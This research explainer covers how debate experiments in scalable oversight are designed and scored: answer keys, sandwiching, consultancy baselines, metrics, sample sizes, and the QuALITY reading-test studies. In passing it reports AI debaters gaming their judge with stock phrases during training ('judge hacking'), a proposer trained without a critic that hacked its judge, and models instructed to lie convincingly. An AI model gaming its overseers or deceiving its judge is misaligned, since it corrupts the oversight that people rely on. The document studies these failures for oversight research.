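# Datasets for AI debate experiments: what a benchmark needs to show whether debate recovers correct answers

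## What a debate experiment tests and why it needs known answers

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing verdicts on a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot do or check unaided. Debate experiments test whether the judge reaches the right answer. Researchers score the judge's verdicts against an answer key, so they need a dataset that includes a reference answer for each question.

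### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game with two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing false or misleading claims in the other's case.

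"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees all the considerations for either place. Instead, the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a statement the judge can assess. If both agents play well, that line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

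Irving and colleagues formalized this intuition by analogy with complexity theory, which classes problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. H alone can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a piece of evidence x and H only checks it, the condition for a "yes" becomes ∃x H(q, x), and H can settle problems in the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice wins only if she has a statement that no reply can refute. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

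Counting primes shows how debate works. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below one million, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

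Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year, lists as open questions whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better at persuasion than they are. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many. Such proofs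 don't establish how often a real judge, reading real arguments, sides with the truth.

### One question, from key to verdict

In an invented example, debaters argue over why a ship's captain turned back on the ninth day, using a forty-page ship's log. The correct answer, given in the key, is that drinking water had run short. The experimenters add a false alternative, that the crew refused to sail on, and tell each debater which answer to defend, a design known as assigned positions. Only the debaters can read the log; the judge sees just what they write. The first debater, defending the water shortage, quotes an entry about leaking casks. The second, defending the crew's refusal, quotes a sailor's complaint from the day before and suggests that the captain blamed the casks to save face. The first replies that the complaint was about the food. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads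 the transcript and chooses the water shortage. This matches the key, so the experimenters record a correct verdict. The judge's accuracy is the share of correct verdicts over the whole dataset.

The same question can go through a proposer-critic debate, in which one system produces a solution, another criticises it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. If the proposer blames the crew and the judge accepts this, the answer key shows that the judge was wrong. Nobody has to write a false alternative, but the proposer must sometimes give a wrong answer for the debate to test whether the judge can catch one.

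Experimenters can tell who won a debate without knowing the correct answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ranked debaters by win rate, the frequency with which the judge picks a debater's answer, because it requires no labels. They needed labels to learn whether the winners were right. When two copies of the same model defend a true and a false answer, the judge's accuracy equals the rate at which the true side wins. Known answers therefore let experimenters test the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since accuracy would be 50% if the two were equally easy.

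### Sandwiching

Researchers want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody can check, but they can test whether it recovers correct answers only on questions with known answers.

The usual solution is sandwiching. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) suggests choosing a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looking for a way to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. In one example, people who cannot program try to get a model to write short functions as well as it does after feedback from expert software engineers. In another, people fluent in only one of two languages try to get translations as good as those bilinguals can get from the model. The weaker group is in the position everyone would be in with a more capable AI, except that the stronger group can check the answers.

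Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts may use the model however they like but get no help from experts, not even from existing expert writing. The experts only assess the result at the end. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the cycle, aiming to find a method that works at the first attempt without experts. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the labels of existing multiple-choice tests, and debate experiments have largely followed them. Labels cost less than experts, but without experts the researchers cannot measure as precisely how good the best attainable supervision would be.

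The trial by Bowman and colleagues also shows how a sandwiching experiment can fail. Each of its two tests had five participants, and in each group one person working without the model far outscored the other four, by 84% to 57% on exam questions and by 89% to 49% on timed reading. Both of these people also beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because the design requires participants who lack something the model can supply. Similarly, on the specific questions in a debate dataset, the judge must be weaker than the people or records behind the answer key.

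Experimenters can create this situation artificially. A commenter on Cotra's post proposed giving people who could do the task too little time, or withholding relevant facts from them. Irving and colleagues had already planned to give the agents an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning by showing them material hidden from the judge, and they tried this in a small experiment with images.

Any conclusion drawn from sandwiching about performance beyond the tested range is an inference. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, if a non-expert using debate reaches expert performance, this is evidence that an expert using debate could reliably perform above the human level. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the gap between non-expert and expert resembles the gap between expert and superhuman system. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*,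 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) expect future systems to exceed people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. A judge whose only disadvantage is not having read a text reproduces only part of that gap.

### What debate has to beat

An accuracy of 80% after debate means little if the judge would have scored 80% without it. Researchers therefore also ask the judge the same questions under other conditions.

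| Condition | What the judge gets | What a win for debate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question and the possible answers | The arguments supplied something the judge lacked |
| Consultancy, assigned position | One AI defending an answer that the experimenter picked, wrong half the time | An opponent protects the judge from an adviser who may be lying |
| Consultancy, chosen position | One AI defending the answer it would give itself | An opponent helps even when the adviser is usually right |
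| Full information | The hidden source material, without debaters | Debate serves the judge better than reading the source; even a tie would be strong evidence |

The judge's accuracy when answering alone is the baseline. The full-information condition shows roughly the best accuracy a judge of that ability could reach, and it makes sense only where the experimenters have hidden something. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, model judges scored 48% alone, 54% with a consultant, 76% with debate and 92.5% with the full text. Debate therefore recovered a little over three fifths of the accuracy the judges lost by not having the text, a fraction that can't be calculated from the debate and consultancy scores alone.

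*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline. It was designed as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model according to people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, this training teaches the model to sound truthful. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time simulates this failure, and the judge starts with the same even odds as in a debate. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's word limit so the judge would read about as much as in a debate.

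The even split makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 100% on questions where the consultant is right and 0% on the rest, which averages to 50% however much the consultant knows. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. At that rate, a judge can score at most 60%, even if it is correct every time it rejects the consultant's answer. Some of debate's lead over assigned consultancy therefore reflects the judge's credulity, which does less damage when two advisers contradict each other.

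When a consultant chooses which answer to defend, a judge can do well by simply believing it. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that even a potentially scheming AI can be left to pick its own side, provided that training pushes it to be as convincing as possible. In the tests by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a source text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. A judge who always trusted it would have had the same scores. Debate improves on them only if it helps the judge reject the consultant's wrong answers without also rejecting too many correct ones. Kenton and colleagues found that with an opponent present, judges recognised wrong choices far more often but accepted right ones somewhat less often. On the questions with a source text, judges were still more accurate overall with the lone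 consultant.

Kenton and colleagues think assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They would consider it strong evidence for debate if debate significantly outperformed direct answering, and stronger evidence if it matched a judge with the full text. In their experiments, debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. It clearly beat direct answering only when the judge lacked the source text, and it never did as well as a judge who could read that text.

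Debaters can also be assigned positions or choose their own. In the 2018 game they choose, and both may defend the same answer, so neither earns a reward for fooling the judge. In their experiments, however, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, partly because human debaters might otherwise both tell the truth. If the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would adopt it. Assigning positions also ensures that someone defends a wrong answer on every question. A model that chooses its own position and is right 88% of the time would defend a wrong answer on only about 15 of 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues drew for each task. But a debater assigned to lie may not argue as hard. Kenton and colleagues note that their models had been trained to be honest, which may have weakened them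 on the false side and so made debate look better than it is. To test chosen positions, they reused the assigned debates and treated whichever debater held the model's preferred answer as the chooser, so the two debaters could never agree.

### Testing a judge and training debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward, the agents improve by playing against copies of themselves, and the trained system can then answer questions without debating. Most of the experiments above are narrower. They prompt existing models to argue and measure the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues explicitly call this a proxy, because in theory debate gives accurate supervision only once training is complete.

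A test of the judge uses the answer key to score verdicts. A training experiment also uses it to measure whether the debaters' own answers became more accurate. The key must stay out of the reward, because debate is supposed to work without known answers. High judge accuracy at the outset does not guarantee that training will make the debaters more accurate. A judge who is wrong on one question in five rewards a false answer on each of those questions, and training can steer debaters towards the arguments that produce these mistakes.

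### Why records of human debates do not serve

Large archives of material from human debates in front of judges already exist. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) contains over 3.5 million documents that American high-school and college teams used as evidence between 2014 and 2022. The paper describes fields for each document's author, date and source, the round in which a team used it, the type of argument, and a "tag", a one-sided summary of the point the document is meant to support. Debaters often write the tag first and then look for a document to fit. Roush and colleagues built the collection for argument mining and summarization, and they score machine-written summaries against the tags, so the tags serve as a reference for what a team wanted to claim, not for whether the claim is true.

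A list of who won each round could not serve as an answer key, because it would record only which side the judges preferred, and a debate experiment tests whether judges prefer the right side. Many of the motions are policy proposals, for which no one could write a key anyway. Tournament conventions also differ from the 2018 game. Competitive debaters lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered, while a debater in the game can win by exposing a single flaw. Experiments can still use human debaters. Michael and colleagues recruited theirs largely from New York University's debate team and gave them reading-comprehension questions with known answers. They could therefore measure how often judges were right, which was 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy.

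A dataset needs an answer key, but its suitability also depends on what separates the judge from the debaters, where the key comes from, how a debater comes to argue the wrong side, how hard the questions are, how many there are, and how the experimenters score the verdicts.

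## Scoring the judge and deciding how many questions are needed

Accuracy is a good metric for debates between two answers when exactly one is right, because a judge who guesses will score about 50%. Proposer-critic debates are harder to score because the share of solutions the judge should accept depends on how good the proposer is.

### Scores for accepting and rejecting solutions

Each verdict on a solution falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are correct solutions that the judge accepts, and false negatives (FN) are correct solutions that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are wrong solutions that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are wrong solutions that it accepts.

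| Score | Formula | What the dataset must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all verdicts | The same mix of right and wrong solutions in every condition |
| F1, correct solutions | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Enough correct solutions |
| F1, wrong solutions | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | Enough wrong solutions |
| Macro-F1 | The mean of the two F1 scores | Enough of both |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | Enough of both, and a judge that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects |
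| Proposer accuracy | (TP + FN) / all solutions | A key that can mark whatever answer the proposer gives |

F1 for correct solutions combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 for wrong solutions does the same for rejections. The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means every verdict matches the key and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to it.

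Suppose that 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 0.80. F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is about 0.44. The Matthews formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention is treated as 0, meaning no correlation. A second judge accepts 64 of the 80 correct solutions and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is also 0.80, but its higher macro-F1 (0.74) and Matthews coefficient (0.51) show that it distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones better than the first judge does.

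Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, score judges by macro-F1 because accuracy would favour a judge that defaults to one verdict. The share of correct solutions differs between their model pairings, and consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer. They also point out that if verdicts serve as training rewards, accepting a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Separate F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions show where a judge has improved.

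Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, track a judge's Matthews coefficient while the proposer trains against it, and treat a fall as the sign of judge hacking. They chose this coefficient because it uses all four groups of verdicts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and depends less than accuracy on the mix of right and wrong solutions.

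The coefficient still depends somewhat on the mix of correct and wrong solutions. For example, a judge that is right about 80% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones would have a coefficient of 0.60 when half the solutions are correct, 0.51 when 80% are, and 0.31 when 95% are. The coefficient can therefore fall during training just because the proposer improves. This does not explain the decline that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observed when they trained a proposer without a critic, because proposer accuracy eventually fell in those runs too, which on its own would tend to raise the coefficient.

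Proposer accuracy measures the debater's performance and matters most in training experiments. An accurate proposer supplies few wrong solutions, which limits what an experiment can show about the judge. If a judge accepts three out of ten wrong solutions, its estimated error rate is 30%, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points. When the answer key contains only final answers, proposer accuracy also counts solutions that reach the right number through flawed reasoning as correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

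### Calibration

A judge can also state how confident it is. It is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance are right, and so on for other levels of confidence. Experimenters can check this by sorting verdicts into confidence bands, but that takes many questions. If 128 questions are split evenly among ten bands, each band holds about 13, which is too few to distinguish 70% accuracy from 50%.

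Calibration alone is not enough, because a judge that always assigns 50% to each of two answers is perfectly calibrated but useless. Researchers therefore prefer scores that depend on both confidence and correctness. If p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer, the log score is log p, and the two-answer Brier score is 2(1 − p)², where lower is better. The log score falls to minus infinity when the judge gives the right answer zero probability, while the Brier score never exceeds 2.

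For example, a judge that is always 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.66, while a judge that always says 50% scores 0.50. The first judge is more accurate, but its stated confidence would badly mislead anyone who relied on it.

### The agent score difference

All the scores for verdicts above measure whether the judge ends up right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong basis for comparing oversight procedures. They give the example of a judge who always believes an AI that chooses its own answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right more than 90% of the time when it chose its own answers to a sample of school mathematics problems, so such a judge would be more accurate than most procedures, although nobody would be overseeing the AI.

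They propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs each question twice, once with the AI defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. Let p⊤ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p⊥ the probability that it gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

log p⊤ − log p⊥.

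If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying AI with probability 0.6, the agent score difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive value means that the AI scores better by telling the truth. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs and a gullible judge may believe whichever side it hears. In a debate between identical debaters who write simultaneously, the two runs are the same debate with the roles exchanged, so the probabilities do add up to one. The agent score difference then gives the same information as an ordinary score for the judge.

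With this measure, experimenters can also compare debate with a judge who hears no arguments. In that case the AI earns more by defending whatever the judge already believes, so the score shows how often those beliefs are right. For consultancy, experimenters no longer need to assume how often the consultant lies, because they measure honest and lying consultants separately.

The logarithmic form depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a judge that believes the truthful AI with probability 0.08 and the liar with probability 0.06 also gets 0.29, even though it barely believes either of them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on Brier scores for their results, mainly to avoid infinite values. As they print it, the formula reduces to 2(p⊤ − p⊥), which runs from −2 to 2 and gives this sceptical judge only 0.04.

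They demonstrated the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer for each. The debaters and consultants were two Claude models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model with no calculator.

| Procedure | Agent score difference | Implied gap, p⊤ − p⊥ |
|---|---|---|
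| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument from one side | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate scored highest, but its lead over the judge alone was small, equivalent to adding roughly three to five percentage points to the probability that the judge gave to the right answer. The published table has no confidence intervals, and with 100 questions a difference of that size could be noise. The number of turns made no significant difference, and neither did whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or in turn.

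Consultancy did so badly that chance probably doesn't explain it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The prompts may also have contributed, because the consultants' prompt said that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while the debate and single-argument conditions shared a different prompt.

Debaters that were more persuasive overall also gained more from defending the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take this as a sign that debate may keep working as models improve, though they tested only five debater set-ups and one judge. They describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. It relies on models that lie convincingly when instructed to, which may not resemble how a model behaves when it deceives without being told to, and it covers only questions with known answers. The results are also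 averages, and a rare failure could matter more in an oversight system.

### Balanced classes and order effects

Judges may favour an answer because of where it appears. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, lists response position among the systematic biases of AI judges, along with length, a confident tone and a preference for the judge's own output. Elasky and colleagues expect the same kinds of bias when AI judges read debates.

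Suppose a judge picks the first answer on the list for one question in five, regardless of the arguments, and decides the rest with 80% accuracy. It scores 84% if the correct answer always comes first, 64% if it always comes second, and 74% if it comes first half the time. Random placement gives an even split only on average, so in a small dataset it is safer to place the correct answer first on exactly half the questions, or to present every question in both orders. Presenting both orders also measures the bias directly, by showing how often the judge changes its verdict when only the order changes.

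When debaters take turns, the second has read the first one's argument and may have the last word, so the defender of the true answer should speak first in half the debates. Elasky and colleagues avoid this imbalance by having both sides write each round simultaneously, without seeing what the other is writing.

If the debaters are different models, each question should also be run with each model defending the correct answer. Otherwise, if the stronger model happens to defend the correct answer more often, debate will look better than it is. Two answer orders, two speaking orders and two assignments of models to answers make eight runs per question. With identical debaters, four are enough.

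Proposer-critic debates have no false alternative to reposition, so the experimenter needs to balance the number of correct and wrong solutions instead. They can sample several solutions to each problem from the proposer and keep one correct and one wrong, so that a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. However, some problems will be too easy or too hard for the proposer to produce both, and dropping them changes the difficulty of the dataset. Accuracy on an even mix also doesn't measure how often the judge would be right about the proposer's usual output.

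### How many questions are enough

A debate experiment can be analysed statistically like any other test made of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a dataset as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The score on the dataset then estimates the score on that population. For right-or-wrong verdicts, its standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is accuracy and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

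If a judge scores 70% on 128 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so the confidence interval is about ±8 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. The formula uses an approximation that becomes unreliable in small datasets. Below 100 questions, Arawjo recommends special methods and warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data.

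Most debate experiments compare two conditions, such as debate and consultancy, and this usually takes more questions. The number depends on the size of the difference δ that the experimenter wants to be able to detect and on the power of the test, the chance of detecting it if it exists. With 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions per condition is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

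when the two conditions use different questions. As an illustration, detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 questions per condition.

Using the same questions in both conditions is far more efficient, because hard questions then lower both scores. What counts is the share of questions d on which the two verdicts differ in correctness. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a general formula for paired comparisons, which for right-or-wrong verdicts comes to

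(1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

If the verdicts differ on 15% of questions, the same rise takes about 460 questions in this illustration. Debate would correct the judge on about 46 of them and mislead it on about 23. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, compares only these two counts. If debate changed more verdicts in both directions, so that 30% differed, the number of questions needed would double to about 930. The share of verdicts that differ, d, is hard to guess in advance, so it is worth estimating with a small pilot run.

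Kotawala also warns against taking the number that a common sample-size calculator gives for two separate groups and reducing it according to the correlation between their scores. With three of the five tools and formulas he compared, this gives about half the correct number. In his example of a difference between 65% and 60%, it gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

By the same arithmetic, if verdicts differ on 15% of 128 paired questions, the test can reliably detect only a difference of about 9 points or more. It would often miss a smaller benefit from debate, so a non-significant result on such a dataset is weak evidence that debate does nothing.

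Elasky and colleagues' results show how the number of problems affects the precision of the estimate. In two of their model pairings, debate raised macro-F1 by 0.14 over consultancy. The 95% interval ran from about 0.11 to 0.18 on 976 programming problems and from 0.06 to 0.23 on 120 logic puzzles. Since macro-F1 is not an average over questions, they bootstrapped these intervals, resampling whole problems 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. For the two pairings in which debate had no significant effect, they calculated the smallest difference they could have detected and concluded only that debate did not help by more than about 3 to 5 points.

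Testing debate on several datasets or model pairings further raises the number of questions needed. With five independent comparisons and no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 23%. Elasky and colleagues corrected for this, and their three positive results remained significant.

### Why repeated judgments do not replace questions

Judging each question many times does not make up for having a small dataset. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the error caused by variation between a model's answers to the same question from the error caused by having drawn one set of questions instead of another. Repetition averages out only the first kind.

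How much repetition helps depends on how similar the verdicts on one question are. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same question and each question gets m judgments, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent verdicts. This follows from Miller's formula for grouped questions when all groups have the same size. Dividing the number of verdicts by this factor gives the number of independent verdicts they are worth. For 100 questions and an illustrative correlation of 0.3:

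| Judgments per question | Total verdicts | Worth in independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | about 230 |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 270 |
| 50 | 5,000 | about 320 |
| No limit | No limit | about 330 |

An experimenter who treated the 5,000 verdicts as independent would report an accuracy of 70% with an interval of ±1.3 points, but the correct interval is about ±5 points. Nearly all the benefit of repeated judging comes from the first ten judgments on each question, and more judgments can't raise the effective sample size above about 330 questions.

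Real correlations may well be higher. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 when models repeatedly answered questions in a programming benchmark. If debate verdicts were as strongly correlated, 5,000 verdicts on 100 questions would give only as much information as about 105 to 170 independent verdicts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that training with a critic gave higher peak proposer accuracy than training without one. They warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treated several solutions to the same question as independent. They say that a proper correction would first combine the results for each question.

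Repetition is still useful when verdicts are erratic. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and very noisy answers, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Judging the same transcript again averages out only the judge's inconsistency, while rerunning the whole debate also averages out chance differences in the debaters' arguments. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to make results look steadier. Doing so changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

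Separate questions can also be related. Reading-comprehension datasets often ask several questions about one passage, and a judge who misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this in DROP made the standard error about three times as large as treating the questions as independent, as if only about one in ten questions had added information. In RACE-H, another such dataset, the standard error was only 10% larger. For precise results from a fixed number of debates, experimenters should therefore prefer many passages with one question each. If several questions share a passage, they should also report the number of passages.

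## Questions about material the judge cannot see

Hiding relevant material from the judge creates an information gap, because the debaters have seen it and the judge learns about it only through them. The best-known early debate experiments used this design, mostly with short stories as the hidden material.

### A few pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues first tried this kind of debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players see an image, and one names the correct digit while the other names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is an image classifier that was trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It picks whichever of the two named digits it scores higher. The players are search programs with full access to the judge, and they explore thousands of possible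 continuations before each move.

The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four when there were no players. In the debates, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was demanding because the honest player had to be able to beat all nine possible false digits.

The liar had to name its digit before the first move. When Irving and colleagues dropped this rule and let the liar win if the judge picked any wrong digit, the honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A liar that can change its answer as evidence comes in is much harder to catch, which is a good reason to fix the false answer in advance.

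However, comparing against random pixels is a weak test. The judge may have improved only because a player that knew the digit chose half the pixels. The results include no condition in which one player chose all the pixels, so they cannot separate the effect of competition from that of well-chosen evidence.

In most of the successful lies, the dishonest player claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To refute an 8, the honest player would have needed to show an empty spot where an 8 has a stroke.

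Neither player could fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues consider this essential, since nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. They also played an informal version in which people debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. Debaters could describe any part of the photograph in words, but each could reveal only one pixel. If one of them lied about the colour of a spot, the other could reveal it, so a debater who chose not to was in effect conceding the point. A small amount of checkable evidence therefore supported many unchecked claims.

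### The QuALITY reading test

To run debates in ordinary language, researchers needed long texts with questions that a judge could not answer by guessing. They found these in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test how well models understand long documents. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts with an average length of about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Three quarters of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, and most of these stories are science fiction. The rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction.

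Pang and colleagues hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Two separate groups of readers then tested the questions.

To check the answers, three or five readers with no time limit read the whole text, answered each question and said whether it had a single best answer. They also estimated how much of the text a reader would need and named the most tempting wrong answer, or best distractor. The answer key is the majority vote of these readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found unclear, which left 88% of the original 7,620. When new readers answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority vote matched the key on 93.5%.

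Five other readers saw the question and the possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer. Pang and colleagues put a question in the hard subset, which contains 3,360 questions, if most of these readers got it wrong. They paid the writers bonuses for such questions. In the sample, new readers with unlimited time matched the key on 89% of the hard questions. These questions suit debate well because the text contains the answer, but finding it takes work.

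Debate experiments usually keep two of the four answers, the correct one and the best distractor. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and that using the best distractor reduced this problem because the stories were ambiguous enough to support it. But the readers in QuALITY rarely agreed on which distractor was best. Their median agreement was 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On some questions the lying debater may therefore have had a weak answer to defend, which would make debate look better than it is.

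### Checked quotations

Khan and colleagues point out that if the judge cannot see the story, a lying debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer is right. Experimenters therefore let debaters quote the text and tell the judge to trust only verified quotations, which software has matched to the original.

Experimenters may also need to limit how much debaters can quote, because debaters who quoted the whole story would give the judge the same information they have. Michael and colleagues allowed 250 characters of quotation in each 750-character turn. Their stories averaged 27,700 characters, and a typical debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

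A verified quotation can still mislead. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) includes a debate about where one character, Dan, takes another, Blote, in a flying machine. The correct answer is a prison and the distractor is a time machine factory. The debater defending the factory produced verified quotations in which Dan looks up a company called "Time, Incorporated" and points out a building, and Blote exclaims that they must have reached the assembly area. The debater defending the prison quoted a passage in which the machine passes through a barred door, but the software marked it as unverified. The check rejected even harmless copying errors. As a result, the evidence for the correct answer looked less trustworthy to the judge than the evidence for the wrong one.

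### The experiments from 2022 to 2024

Debate did not help people answer hard questions in the first experiments that used QuALITY. Alicia Parrish, one of the dataset's creators, and her colleagues published two such experiments in 2022, both with human debaters and judges. One had a single turn of arguments and the other had two.

Michael and colleagues used longer debates between people and found a benefit. They took only questions from the hard subset that were about Gutenberg stories and that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They also left out questions that readers thought needed just a sentence or two of context, so that a debater could not win with a single quotation. The judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but lost a few points for every extra round. Michael and colleagues attributed the different outcome to their debates being longer, more flexible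 and more interactive, an explanation that Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) repeat in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Since several things changed at once, nobody can say which mattered.

The benefit itself is uncertain. Michael and colleagues compared 154 debates with 96 consultancies and found a difference of ten percentage points, which was only just significant (p = 0.04). They began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and the group of debaters changed in the meantime.

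When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did. A consultant that deceives poorly makes consultancy look safer than it is, so an experiment that uses one can miss a real benefit of debate.

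Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 to debate through reinforcement learning. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and the judge's preference set the reward. At first the debaters learned stock phrases that the judge liked, such as conceding that the other answer might seem correct "at first glance". This is a simple form of judge hacking, or winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors. Radhakrishnan solved the problem by training the judge alongside the debaters, using the answer key. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. These scores average over debaters of different strengths, so the rise reflects a better judge. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy.

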